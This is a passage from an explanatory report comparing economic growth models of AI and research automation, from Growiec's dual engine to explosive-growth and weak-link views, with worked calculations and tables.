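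The first case is an economy without research capital. Programs choose the experiments and interpret the results, but people run the experiments by hand. Production still needs human thinking.

1. The flow of ideas is A^φ·Φ(L, S_R), where L is constant manual work and S_R is the research software supplied by people and programs.
2. Automation lets S_R grow without limit. Because the elasticity of substitution is below one, Φ still cannot exceed b·L.
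3. Knowledge therefore grows by at most b·L/A^(1−φ) a year, which falls to zero for any φ below one.
4. Output depends on machines and on A·N. For output to keep growing at the machine accumulation rate, A would have to grow at least that fast forever, which step 3 rules out.

Growth fades, as it does when nothing is automated. The paper's formula for that case is consistent with this. With φ = 1, the growth rate is b·L, which does not depend on the amount of thinking, so automating the thinking cannot raise it.

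Automation would still give research a temporary boost. Suppose ideas arrive in proportion to L·S_R/(L + S_R), and researchers already supply three units of software (S_R) for each unit of manual work (L). Ideas then arrive at 75 percent of their maximum rate, so unlimited software could give a one-time increase of a third.

The other doubtful result concerns an economy that has research capital and automates only research, with φ = 0.

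1. The flow of ideas is Φ(K, S_R). Research software now includes programs, whose output is proportional to A·K. It grows faster than the machines that run them, so machines become the limit and Φ approaches b·K.
2. Knowledge then grows at the rate b·K/A.
3. Output could reach the machine accumulation rate only if A/K rose without limit, because production still depends on human thinking.
4. If A/K did rise without limit, K/A would fall to zero and so would the growth of knowledge. Knowledge would then fall behind machines, which is a contradiction.
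5. K/A must therefore settle where b·K/A = s·F(1, N·A/K) − δ. Since A/K is finite at that point, growth is below the machine accumulation rate.

In the worked economy, b is 0.0261 and N is 1, so the condition is

0.0261·K/A = 0.30/(1 + K/A) − 0.05

The solution is K/A = 1.96, which gives growth of about 5.1 percent. Automating research more than doubles the growth rate but leaves it far below the published 25 percent. If each research machine produced ten times as many ideas, growth would be 14 percent, and with a hundred times as many it would be 23 percent. As research improves, growth approaches the machine accumulation rate but never reaches it.

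The published result holds when φ is positive, because A^φ then keeps raising each research machine's output, so knowledge grows faster than the stock of machines.

Growiec's May 2025 lecture slides repeat both doubtful results unchanged. *Industry 4.0?*, his 2023 follow-up paper, leaves out economies that automate only research. But in one of its formulas, ideas are proportional to machines while production needs human thinking, and that formula gives the same kind of balanced rate as step 5.

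### A later version of the model

In *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec also changes how spillovers work. The factor A^φ in the earlier model multiplies the whole idea production function, so knowledge makes each research machine more productive without limit. Growiec now rules this out on the same thermodynamic grounds as for machines in production. In the new version, knowledge improves only the thinking in research:

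Ȧ = Φ(K, A^φ·N)

When human thinking limits research, this is Jones's equation and φ means what it does in his model, so one can compare the model directly with the evidence. The next table applies the new version to the worked economy, with research capital and a constant population. The middle column follows Growiec's results. The right-hand column is again this reference's own calculation, which applies his equations to the case he leaves out.

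| φ, as Jones defines it | Neither production nor research automated | Only research automated |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Between 0 and 1 | Fades to zero | 5.1% |
| 0 | Fades to zero | Steady, below 5.1% |
| Below 0 | Fades to zero | Fades to zero |

Every entry in this table is well below 25 percent. Without research capital, every entry would be zero, because a fixed number of people would eventually produce a fixed number of ideas each year.

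Research machines are therefore necessary but not sufficient for lasting growth in this version. If no thinking is automated, growth lasts only if φ is at least one, and Bloom and colleagues found strong evidence that it is lower. Growth would then fade even if laboratories had the best equipment, at a speed that depends on φ. Once human thinking limits research, technology growth that starts at 2 percent takes 250 years to halve if φ is 0.8, the value from computer chips, but 17 years if φ is −2, the aggregate American value.

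A φ of exactly one also faces Jones's objection to Romer. American research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s. The same increase in the number of researchers would raise long-run growth in the worked example's economy from 2 percent to 4.9 percent, but growth in the United States has shown no comparable rise.

Growiec thinks digital technology has probably strengthened spillovers. Search engines and digitised journals make existing knowledge easier to find, and AI can help researchers connect distant fields. He accepts that specialised lines of research, such as fitting more transistors on a chip, may run into physical limits. The argument is plausible, but stronger spillovers may still be too weak to raise φ to one. The chip data cover the digital era, and research productivity fell throughout.

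The case for research machines is stronger if research is automated. The threshold for φ then drops from one to zero, because the number of programs grows with the number of machines that run them. If φ is 0.8, an economy with automated research and research capital grows by 5.1 percent a year, while the same economy without research capital stagnates. If φ is −2, growth fades with or without research capital.

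*Industry 4.0?* also allows for knowledge that people lose or that goes out of date. Growiec finds that steady growth survives this when φ is above 1, and at φ = 1 only if the loss is small. In the example economy without automation, losing 1 percent of knowledge a year cuts growth from 2.0 to 1.1 percent, and losing more than about 2.2 percent ends it. With automated research, a 1 percent loss lowers growth only from 5.1 to 4.6 percent. Growiec puts the actual rate of loss close to zero, and thinks it may have been so since printed books became common.

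### What population growth changes

All these results assume a constant population, which Growiec expects in the long run. If the population grows, growth continues even in the cases that would otherwise end in stagnation. When human thinking limits research and φ is below one, technology grows at the rate n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate, as in Jones's model. Research machines do not change that rate.

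Research spending matters more if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy that spends a fixed share of its savings on research. Knowledge may make new ideas harder to find, but it also raises output and so the research budget. For example, if φ is −2, the budget has a weight of 0.3, and 1 percent more knowledge raises output by two thirds of a percent, the combined effect is −2 + 0.3 × ⅔ = −1.8, so the larger budget offsets only a tenth of the difficulty. With a weight this small, long-run growth still requires population growth, and a higher saving rate or better research raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

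Le Van and colleagues also show that growth need not settle down. Periods of high and low innovation can alternate if existing knowledge makes discovery very difficult and old knowledge becomes obsolete quickly. They describe the parameter values behind their more complex examples as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate of any real economy.

The dual growth engine is very sensitive to population. The next table shows the growth rate that the economy in the worked example would settle at if its population levelled off at different sizes. The middle column assumes φ = 1, with φ as Jones defines it, and the right-hand column holds for any positive φ in the later version of the model.

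| Population compared with today | Neither automated | Only research automated |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Same | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Double | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Four times | 6.5% | 10.2% |

If the population kept growing at 1 percent a year forever, doubling about every 70 years, people would eventually supply more instructions than the machines could use, and output growth in both columns would climb towards 25 percent. The dual engine's steady 2 percent growth therefore requires an exactly constant population as well as a φ of exactly one.

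If the population keeps shrinking, new ideas gradually stop coming and output per person stops growing. Automating research delays this but does not prevent it, because production still needs human thinking. As human thinking becomes scarcer, output falls, and society can afford fewer research machines.

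## The view that automated research makes growth explosive

In Growiec's main model, long-run growth never exceeds the machine accumulation rate, no matter how much of the research is automated. Other economists find that automated research can make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

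The argument for explosive growth starts from Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find, and divides research into sectors. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in another. Better software can speed up research on computer chips, for example, and better chips can run more research software. In the economic feedback loop, research raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

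### The condition for two sectors

A small version with two research sectors, software and chips, shows how the loops combine. It is this reference's own simplification. Let effective computing power be E = C·S·H, where C is the number of chips, S the quality of software and H the quality of chips. Machines do a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H in chip research, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, then

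Ṡ/S = ν_S·E^f_S / S^(1−φ_S)

Ḣ/H = ν_H·E^f_H / H^(1−φ_H)

These are Jones's equation with machines among the researchers. Suppose E rises by 1 percent. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, and software can improve by f_S/(1−φ_S) percent before the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the gain. Chips improve in the same way. Both improvements raise E again. With a fixed number of chips, growth explodes if each round of gains is larger than the last:

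f_S/(1−φ_S) + f_H/(1−φ_H) > 1

The economic loop adds a third term. If 1 percent more effective computing power raises output by f_Y percent, and society spends a constant share of output on chips, the number of chips eventually rises by f_Y percent too. The condition becomes

f_S/(1−φ_S) + f_H/(1−φ_H) + f_Y > 1

Now let machines do all software research but only 5 percent of chip research, and let f_Y be 0.05. Take −0.25 for φ_S, and for φ_H the 0.8 that Jones derived from chip data. The left-hand side is

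1/1.25 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05 = 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.10

When a twentieth of chip research is automated along with software research, a gain of 1 percent leads to a further 1.10 percent, then 1.21 percent, and growth keeps rising. With software research alone, the gains would shrink from 1 percent to 0.80 and then 0.64, and would add up to 5 percent. Automating a twentieth of chip research has such a large effect because chip research has produced large gains for the effort put into it.

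The size of these returns is uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how many times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is 1/(1−φ) in Jones's equation. The estimates for software include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for training image classifiers. For chip technology, Forethought estimates perhaps 4 before a further reduction, and concludes only that the figure is probably well above 1. It puts the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent if machines also build the chips. These judgements come from a rough research note and don't account for regulation and other human obstacles.

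### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation with parameters that match recent trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that a quantity in the model becomes infinite.

The simulation takes that level of automation as given and does not predict when it will arrive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) adds that the model assumes AI can already do research as well as a person, and measures progress by how much computing power such an AI needs. Progress so defined means more researchers of the same ability. Ord sees this as something of a lower bound, since AI developers could also make each system more intelligent.

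The date of the singularity is sensitive to the returns to research. Suppose that machines do all software research, the number of chips is fixed and software at first improves by 100 percent a year. Its growth rate is then proportional to S^φ, by the equation above, and the singularity is 1/φ years away. With a return of 1.2, φ is one sixth and the singularity is six years away. A return of 1.05 gives 21 years, and a return of 1 or less gives no singularity. Forethought's figures for software range from below 1 to above it, so the six-year figure should carry little weight as a forecast.

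Tasks that machines cannot yet do are another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that is for AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI does per chip on those tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited computing power can raise total research at most 100-fold when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, and 10,000-fold when it does 99 percent. Greater capability raises this ceiling, and greater efficiency brings research closer to it, so an explosion requires both to improve quickly.

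Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew the parameters at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of draws. The share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli leaves out chip research and the economic loop, which would make an explosion more likely, and the computing power needed for experiments, a shortage of which would make one less likely. Jones and Tonetti have simulated how tasks that are hard to automate could slow economy-wide growth.

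### An explosion before full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that growth can explode while people still do part of the work. They rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over ever more complex tasks, in research as well as production. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines can do and q the share of research tasks. With constant terms left out, output and ideas follow

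Y = A·K^p·L^(1−p)

Ȧ = A^φ·K^q·L_A^(1−q)

Suppose technology grows by 1 percent. Output and the machine stock can then grow by 1/(1−p) percent, because more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. The extra machines raise research effort by q/(1−p) percent. Keeping technology growing at the same rate takes only 1−φ percent more effort, so growth explodes if

q > (1−p)·(1−φ)

When machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, output reaches infinity at a finite date if that share is above a threshold. The threshold is three quarters for a φ of −2, half for a φ of 0, and one sixth for a φ of 0.8.

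The last of these figures gives reason to doubt the model. Machines already earn about a third of income, so p in this formula is about one third. With φ at 0.8, growth would explode once machines' weight in research reached 0.13, less than half the illustrative 0.3 used earlier. The weight of telescopes, centrifuges and computers may well have passed 0.13 long ago, yet American growth has stayed near 2 percent. Either φ is much lower for the whole economy than for chips, or the formula overstates how well machines substitute for people.

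The prediction of explosive growth may depend on the model's simplifying assumptions. To keep the algebra manageable, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one for this result, though they generally assume a lower value elsewhere in the paper. With a lower value, the tasks people still do would limit output at any fixed level of automation below 100 percent, and growth could explode only if automation kept advancing. They also assume that machines don't wear out, and that the saving rate and the division of machines between production and research stay constant.

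Aghion, Jones and Jones published a proof of the finite date in 2019, but it contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026), a note by one of the three, includes a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in December 2025.

### Better machines or only better instructions

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation without any improvement in technology. Growth then rises to 18 percent a year and stays there, much like Growiec's result. Growth becomes explosive only when they add research, and this depends on what research improves. In their equation, the technology term, A, multiplies all output, so better technology lets the same machines produce more. Knowledge improves only the instructions in Growiec's model, and output per machine has a ceiling.

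This is the main source of the disagreement. Progress that makes each machine do more physical work is machine-improving progress, and it takes one change to add it to Growiec's model. Let knowledge multiply hardware as well as software. Under full automation, hardware is then A·α·K and software is A·ψ·χ·K. Both contain the factor A·K, so

Y = a·A·K

growth of the machine stock = s·a·A − δ

In the worked economy, where a is 1, this rate is 0.30·A − 0.05. The machine stock grows by 25 percent a year when A is 1, 55 percent when A is 2, and 115 percent when A is 4. The growth rate keeps rising as long as A does.

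Forethought makes the same argument with robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, which keeps the growth rate constant. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, doubling their number more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

### With and without research machines

Progress that improves machines also changes what research capital does. The following derivation, which is this report's own, assumes that machines can do every essential task in production, that the population is constant, and that φ, as Growiec originally defined it, is 0.

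Without research capital, a fixed team produces at most b·L new ideas a year. If it works at that limit,

A = A₀ + b·L·t

growth of the machine stock = s·a·(A₀ + b·L·t) − δ

The growth rate rises by the same amount every year, for ever. Output is still finite at every date.

Now give the laboratory machines, and let them do the thinking as well. Research machines are a constant share of all machines, so ideas arrive in proportion to K. Once growth is fast enough to make wear negligible,

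1. Ȧ = b·K and K̇ = s·a·A·K.
2. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dK/dA = (s·a/b)·A, so K approaches (s·a/2b)·A².
3. Putting this into the first equation gives Ȧ = (s·a/2)·A².

Once research is automated, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge itself, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years, so output would reach infinity at a finite date.

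Machines in the laboratory do not make output infinite at a finite date if people still do the thinking. Ideas then arrive at a rate that approaches b·A·N, where N is the fixed number of people. Knowledge grows exponentially, and so does the growth rate of output.

The table shows the growth rate of the machine stock in the worked economy under each of the three cases. In all three, knowledge initially grows by 2 percent a year.

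| Years after full automation of production | No research machines | Research machines, people do the thinking | Research machines, automated thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 32% | 68% |
| 12 | 32% | 33% | 191% |
| 50 | 55% | 77% | Infinite output after 13 years |

The three economies are hard to tell apart for the first five years because the stock of research machines takes time to grow, but by year 12 they differ greatly.

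In the last column, φ affects when output becomes infinite but not whether it does, because the machine stock grows fast enough to overcome any fixed degree of difficulty. This agrees with Korinek and Suh's threshold, which falls to zero when machines do all the production. If φ is −2, so that ideas quickly get much harder to find, output becomes infinite after about 19 years instead of 13.

### How long one round of improvement takes

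Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects infinite output. He treats a singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before the date when the singularity would occur. His main objection is that the equations let improvements feed back instantly. In practice, someone has to design, build and install a better machine before it can help create the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

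If the generation time has a lower limit, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so capability stays finite however large each finite improvement is. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Shrinking to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original length is too slow, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Halving each time is fast enough, as in a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, where AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

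Factories and training runs cannot become infinitely fast, so Ord considers growth that keeps accelerating without a singularity the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. The continuous version of the worked economy reaches infinity in year 13. If machines and knowledge instead respond to each other only once a year, the machine stock is growing by 91 percent a year at that point and by more than 300 percent three years later. This version has no singularity, but its growth is still far above the roughly 34 percent a year that the economy without research machines would have by then.

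### How much better can machines get?

Growiec's thermodynamic objection is more fundamental because it implies that the acceleration would end. If there is a limit to how much physical action a machine can get from each unit of energy, progress in improving machines must end, and growth returns to a constant rate.

A ceiling of this kind restores Growiec's conclusion about the long run. Suppose that machines can become at most ten times as productive. In the worked economy, growth then levels off at 0.30 × 10 − 0.05, or 295 percent a year, with or without research machines. Research machines do change how soon growth reaches that rate, which matters enormously to people alive at the time. It takes about 12 years with automated research, about 115 years if people do the thinking, and about 450 years without research machines.

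Some machines are closer to their physical limits of efficiency than others. A large electric motor already turns more than 90 percent of its electricity into motion, so its efficiency can improve very little. Computers can improve far more. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip introduced in 2024, performs about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller. If it erases a thousand, energy efficiency could still improve 150,000-fold, or about 17 doublings.

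If efficiency doubled every two years, the pace Korinek and Suh give for chip performance under Moore's Law, those doublings would last roughly 34 years. Faster research would complete them sooner. Today's kind of chip will probably not get that far. Forethought reports that experts see the current technology approaching its own fundamental limits, so achieving all the doublings would take a different design.

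Another reply to Growiec is that thermodynamics limits the work a machine gets from a unit of energy, but the rate at which machines accumulate depends on the work a unit of investment buys. Halving the cost of building a robot doubles the work per unit of investment without changing the work per unit of energy. Cheaper machines could therefore keep raising growth until energy made up most of their cost. Growiec is probably right about the infinitely long run, but his limit is of little use for forecasting the first few decades.

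Forethought accepts that acceleration is only ever one part of an S-shaped curve, which steepens, straightens and then flattens. Ord makes the same point about singularities. An equation that predicts infinity can be a good guide to a bounded process when the bound is many orders of magnitude away, even if the equation fits for only a few years.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The derivation above assumes that twice as many research machines produce twice as many ideas. Copying a factory can double output, but a copy of a research team may make the same discovery again.

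Growth models usually include a constant penalty to allow for research machines adding less than proportionally to the flow of ideas. Tadepalli's model has one, as does the model by Jones on which much of this work builds. In the worked example, a constant penalty delays the explosion but cannot prevent it. If doubling the research machines raised the flow of ideas by only 41 percent, output would become infinite in about 22 years instead of 13.

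Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a constant penalty is too mild because it implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. There is a limit to how much research effort society can use at once. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

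Trammell gives two reasons for the limit in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments without shortening any of them. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Machines may be much better at this coordination than people, since a new copy of an AI system needs no training and can read everyone's notes. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which the limit would matter again.

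Better tools can raise the limit. A good simulator lets engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing power. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and distinguishes three outcomes. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual explosion follows. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automating research may raise the growth rate of technology without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

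Output growth would still accelerate in the worked economy under the third outcome. If the number of research machines that can usefully work at once grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, as it does when people do the thinking, and the growth rate of output still rises because each machine in production keeps getting better. If that number were fixed, additional research machines would eventually add nothing, and the growth rate of output would rise by only a constant amount each year, as it does without research capital. The value of research machines under full automation depends heavily on how many can usefully work at once, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He suggests measuring this by having increasingly large teams of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording the team size at which more agents stop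 helping.

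## The view that the hardest tasks keep growth slow

Korinek and Suh obtained explosive growth under partial automation by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it to 0.3, which they consider closer to the historical evidence. Growth still speeds up in their model, but in one of their two forecasts it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Machines keep improving and taking over work, in research as well as production, but the shrinking set of tasks that people still do limits output.

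Aghion, Jones and Jones made the basic argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Jones gives the example of computing, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and American growth stayed near 2 percent over that period. Economists call the tasks that limit output weak links. The standard illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber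 seal failed, regardless of how good its other parts were.

### Perfect machines for a third of the economy

Jones and Tonetti begin with a thought experiment in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, which makes the exponent 1. Tasks then combine like the stages of a journey. If one stage takes a third of the travel time and becomes instantaneous, the traveller can make 1.5 trips in the time that one used to take. When σ is 0.3, the remaining tasks hold output back more:

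1.5^(0.3/0.7) = 1.5^0.43 = 1.19

Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of GDP, or half of what the economy pays to labour. They say perfect machines for this work would raise output by 18 percent, although the formula gives 19. Infinitely productive software would add less than 1 percent, because software makes up only about 2 percent of GDP. If σ were 0.75, perfect machines for cognitive work would more than triple output, and if it were one, output would be infinite.

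"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition, because it means that displaced workers stay idle and nobody invests the extra income. Suppose instead that the other two thirds of GDP divide equally between physical work and machines, and that the displaced workers move into physical work and do it as well as the people already there. By this report's calculation, the gain then rises from 19 to 48 percent. If the economy also invests until it has as many machines per unit of output as before, output ends up 2.7 times as large. That figure is generous, since many of the displaced workers would be worse at physical work than the people already doing it. But the published 18 percent is only the immediate effect, and Jones and Tonetti present it as a preliminary step to a fuller model in which workers move and machines accumulate.

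### What past automation contributed

In the full model, firms use either machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. At the moment of a switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, because machines go on improving at the task faster than people would have done. Jones and Tonetti therefore divide productivity growth, the growth in output that additional machines and workers cannot explain, into two parts:

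productivity growth = all other progress + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Productivity in American private business has grown about 1.2 percent a year since 1950 (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6). Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and nearly all of the growth came from that gap. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have kept improving at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two thirds would have limited output.

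Data on computers fit this account. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs is below one.

### Research paid for out of output

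To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research using the lab-equipment model. In this model, a fixed share of final output funds research, and automating production also automates research, so there is no separate choice about research capital.

The result is a feedback loop whose strength Jones and Tonetti can measure. In the private-business calibration (a calibration is a choice of parameters that makes a model fit the data), 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.13 percent better at their tasks and people 0.5 percent better. Machines eventually earn 0.571 times as much as labour. Taking account of the additional machines that higher output pays for, 1 percent more ideas raises output by

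0.5 + 0.571 × 4.13 = 2.86 percent

One percent more output pays for 1 percent more research. With a spillover exponent φ of −2, the aggregate estimate from Bloom and colleagues, that yields only a third of a percent more ideas. One round of the loop therefore returns

2.86/3 = 0.95

In the first calibration, the measure of increasing returns is 0.95. A gain of 1 percent leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90, and so on, so the gains fade very slowly. In the second calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and the measure is 2.06. Each round of gains is then more than twice as large as the last, and growth explodes.

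As long as the measure is below one, long-run growth of income per person is

g = 0.95·n/(1 − 0.95) = 19·n

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti assume 1 percent, which gives 19 percent a year. That number deserves little weight. With a measure of 0.90 it would be 9 percent, and with a constant population, which Growiec expects, it would be zero.

### The two forecasts

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever be able to do the hardest tasks. In one scenario, about 3 percent of tasks always need a person, while in another, machines can eventually do everything. Their baseline lies between the two, and the share of tasks that need a person shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. They expect some tasks to need a person for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

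In the private-business calibration, the three futures look the same for about 75 years. In each, growth rises from 2.0 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. After that, growth explodes in the second future and fades in the first. If this calibration is right, whether the last few tasks are ever automated has almost no effect on growth in this century.

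In the computer calibration, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, because the calibration treats the whole economy as if it already improved like the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect a mixture of them.

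### If people did all the research

Changing one equation, so that ideas depend on the number of researchers instead of research spending, brings back the choice about research capital. The number of researchers grows with the population at 1 percent a year. With φ at −2, ideas then grow by a third of a percent a year in the long run. In the baseline future, private-business income per person grows 2.86 times as fast as ideas, or 0.95 percent a year.

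The table gives long-run growth in income per person. The 19 percent figure and the infinite incomes are Jones and Tonetti's results, and the other entries are this report's calculations from their equations.

| Future of the hardest tasks | Research paid for out of output | Research by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Some always need a person | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| Human share shrinks towards zero, private-business calibration | 19% | 0.95% |
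| Human share shrinks towards zero, computer calibration | Infinite income at a finite date | 2.1% |
| Machines eventually do every production task | Infinite income at a finite date | Growth keeps rising, income stays finite |

Machines in research make almost no difference to the forecast if some essential tasks stay human forever, but they make a twentyfold difference in the private-business baseline. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion that automation eventually speeds up growth therefore depends heavily on the lab-equipment assumption, which they adopt without testing an alternative. They also assume that research has the same weak links as the rest of the economy.

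### Moll and Imas on the next 15 years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar view of the near future in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), without relying on a single model. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

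Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich an economy will be before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They expect that if most people were asked how much richer the country will be in 15 years, their answers would imply much slower growth than they would predict directly. Growth would also have to rise from today's 2 percent. If it rose steadily and the economy still doubled in 15 years, growth would be above 7 percent by the end of the period.

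In the earlier thought experiment, perfect machines did all cognitive work, physical work stayed human, and σ was 0.3. Output rose 2.7-fold once displaced workers had found other jobs and investment had caught up. By their method, a gain of that size over 15 years adds about 6.8 percentage points to annual growth. Under these assumptions, even a complete takeover of cognitive work would leave growth at about 9 percent a year, including the ordinary 2 percent.

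Moll and Imas accept that a slightly extended textbook model can produce a growth explosion. In practice, they argue, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on personal services, scarce physical goods or anything else that still takes human work.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
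- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

The fifth assumption is not a necessary condition. In the example economy from the earlier sections, growth reached 25 percent once machines could do every essential production task, even though the machines became no more productive after that. Automated research would matter mainly by helping machines reach that point sooner, so it is part of the first assumption. The argument rests mostly on the first two assumptions, which restate the weak-links view that some work is hard to automate and people keep paying for it.

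Moll has bet on a related claim. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses $40,000 if American income per person rises by at least 15 percent within one year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The philosopher William MacAskill is among those on the other side. At the agreed odds of four to one, Moll breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bet therefore commits him only to a chance below 20 percent, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". It also has a higher threshold and an earlier deadline than the claim in the essay.

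### Task shares measured by a chatbot

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. No statistical office records this rate, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential in each sector since at least 1950 and estimate what share of each task machines did in successive decades. For private business, the average estimate rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which gives an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year.

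Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the prompts in their appendix show how rough it still is. The prompt for the motor industry tells the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, a leftover from the prompt for agriculture. They plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times to check that the answers are consistent.

An error in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate could overturn the historical result. If the true rate were half the estimate, the gap between the improvement of machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report that figure in a table of robustness checks but discuss only the milder results. Their estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the gap at no less than 5 points in the January version and 3 in the March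 version. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation, while the later figure for private business is 87 percent.

### An elasticity taken from history

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily machines replace labour in general. Gechert and colleagues find an average of 0.3 across the literature, Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ because they also reflect firms switching whole tasks from people to machines. They make a value above one unlikely, but they don't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5.

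That difference is enough to change the long-run forecast. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for their measure of increasing returns:

measure ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ))/3%

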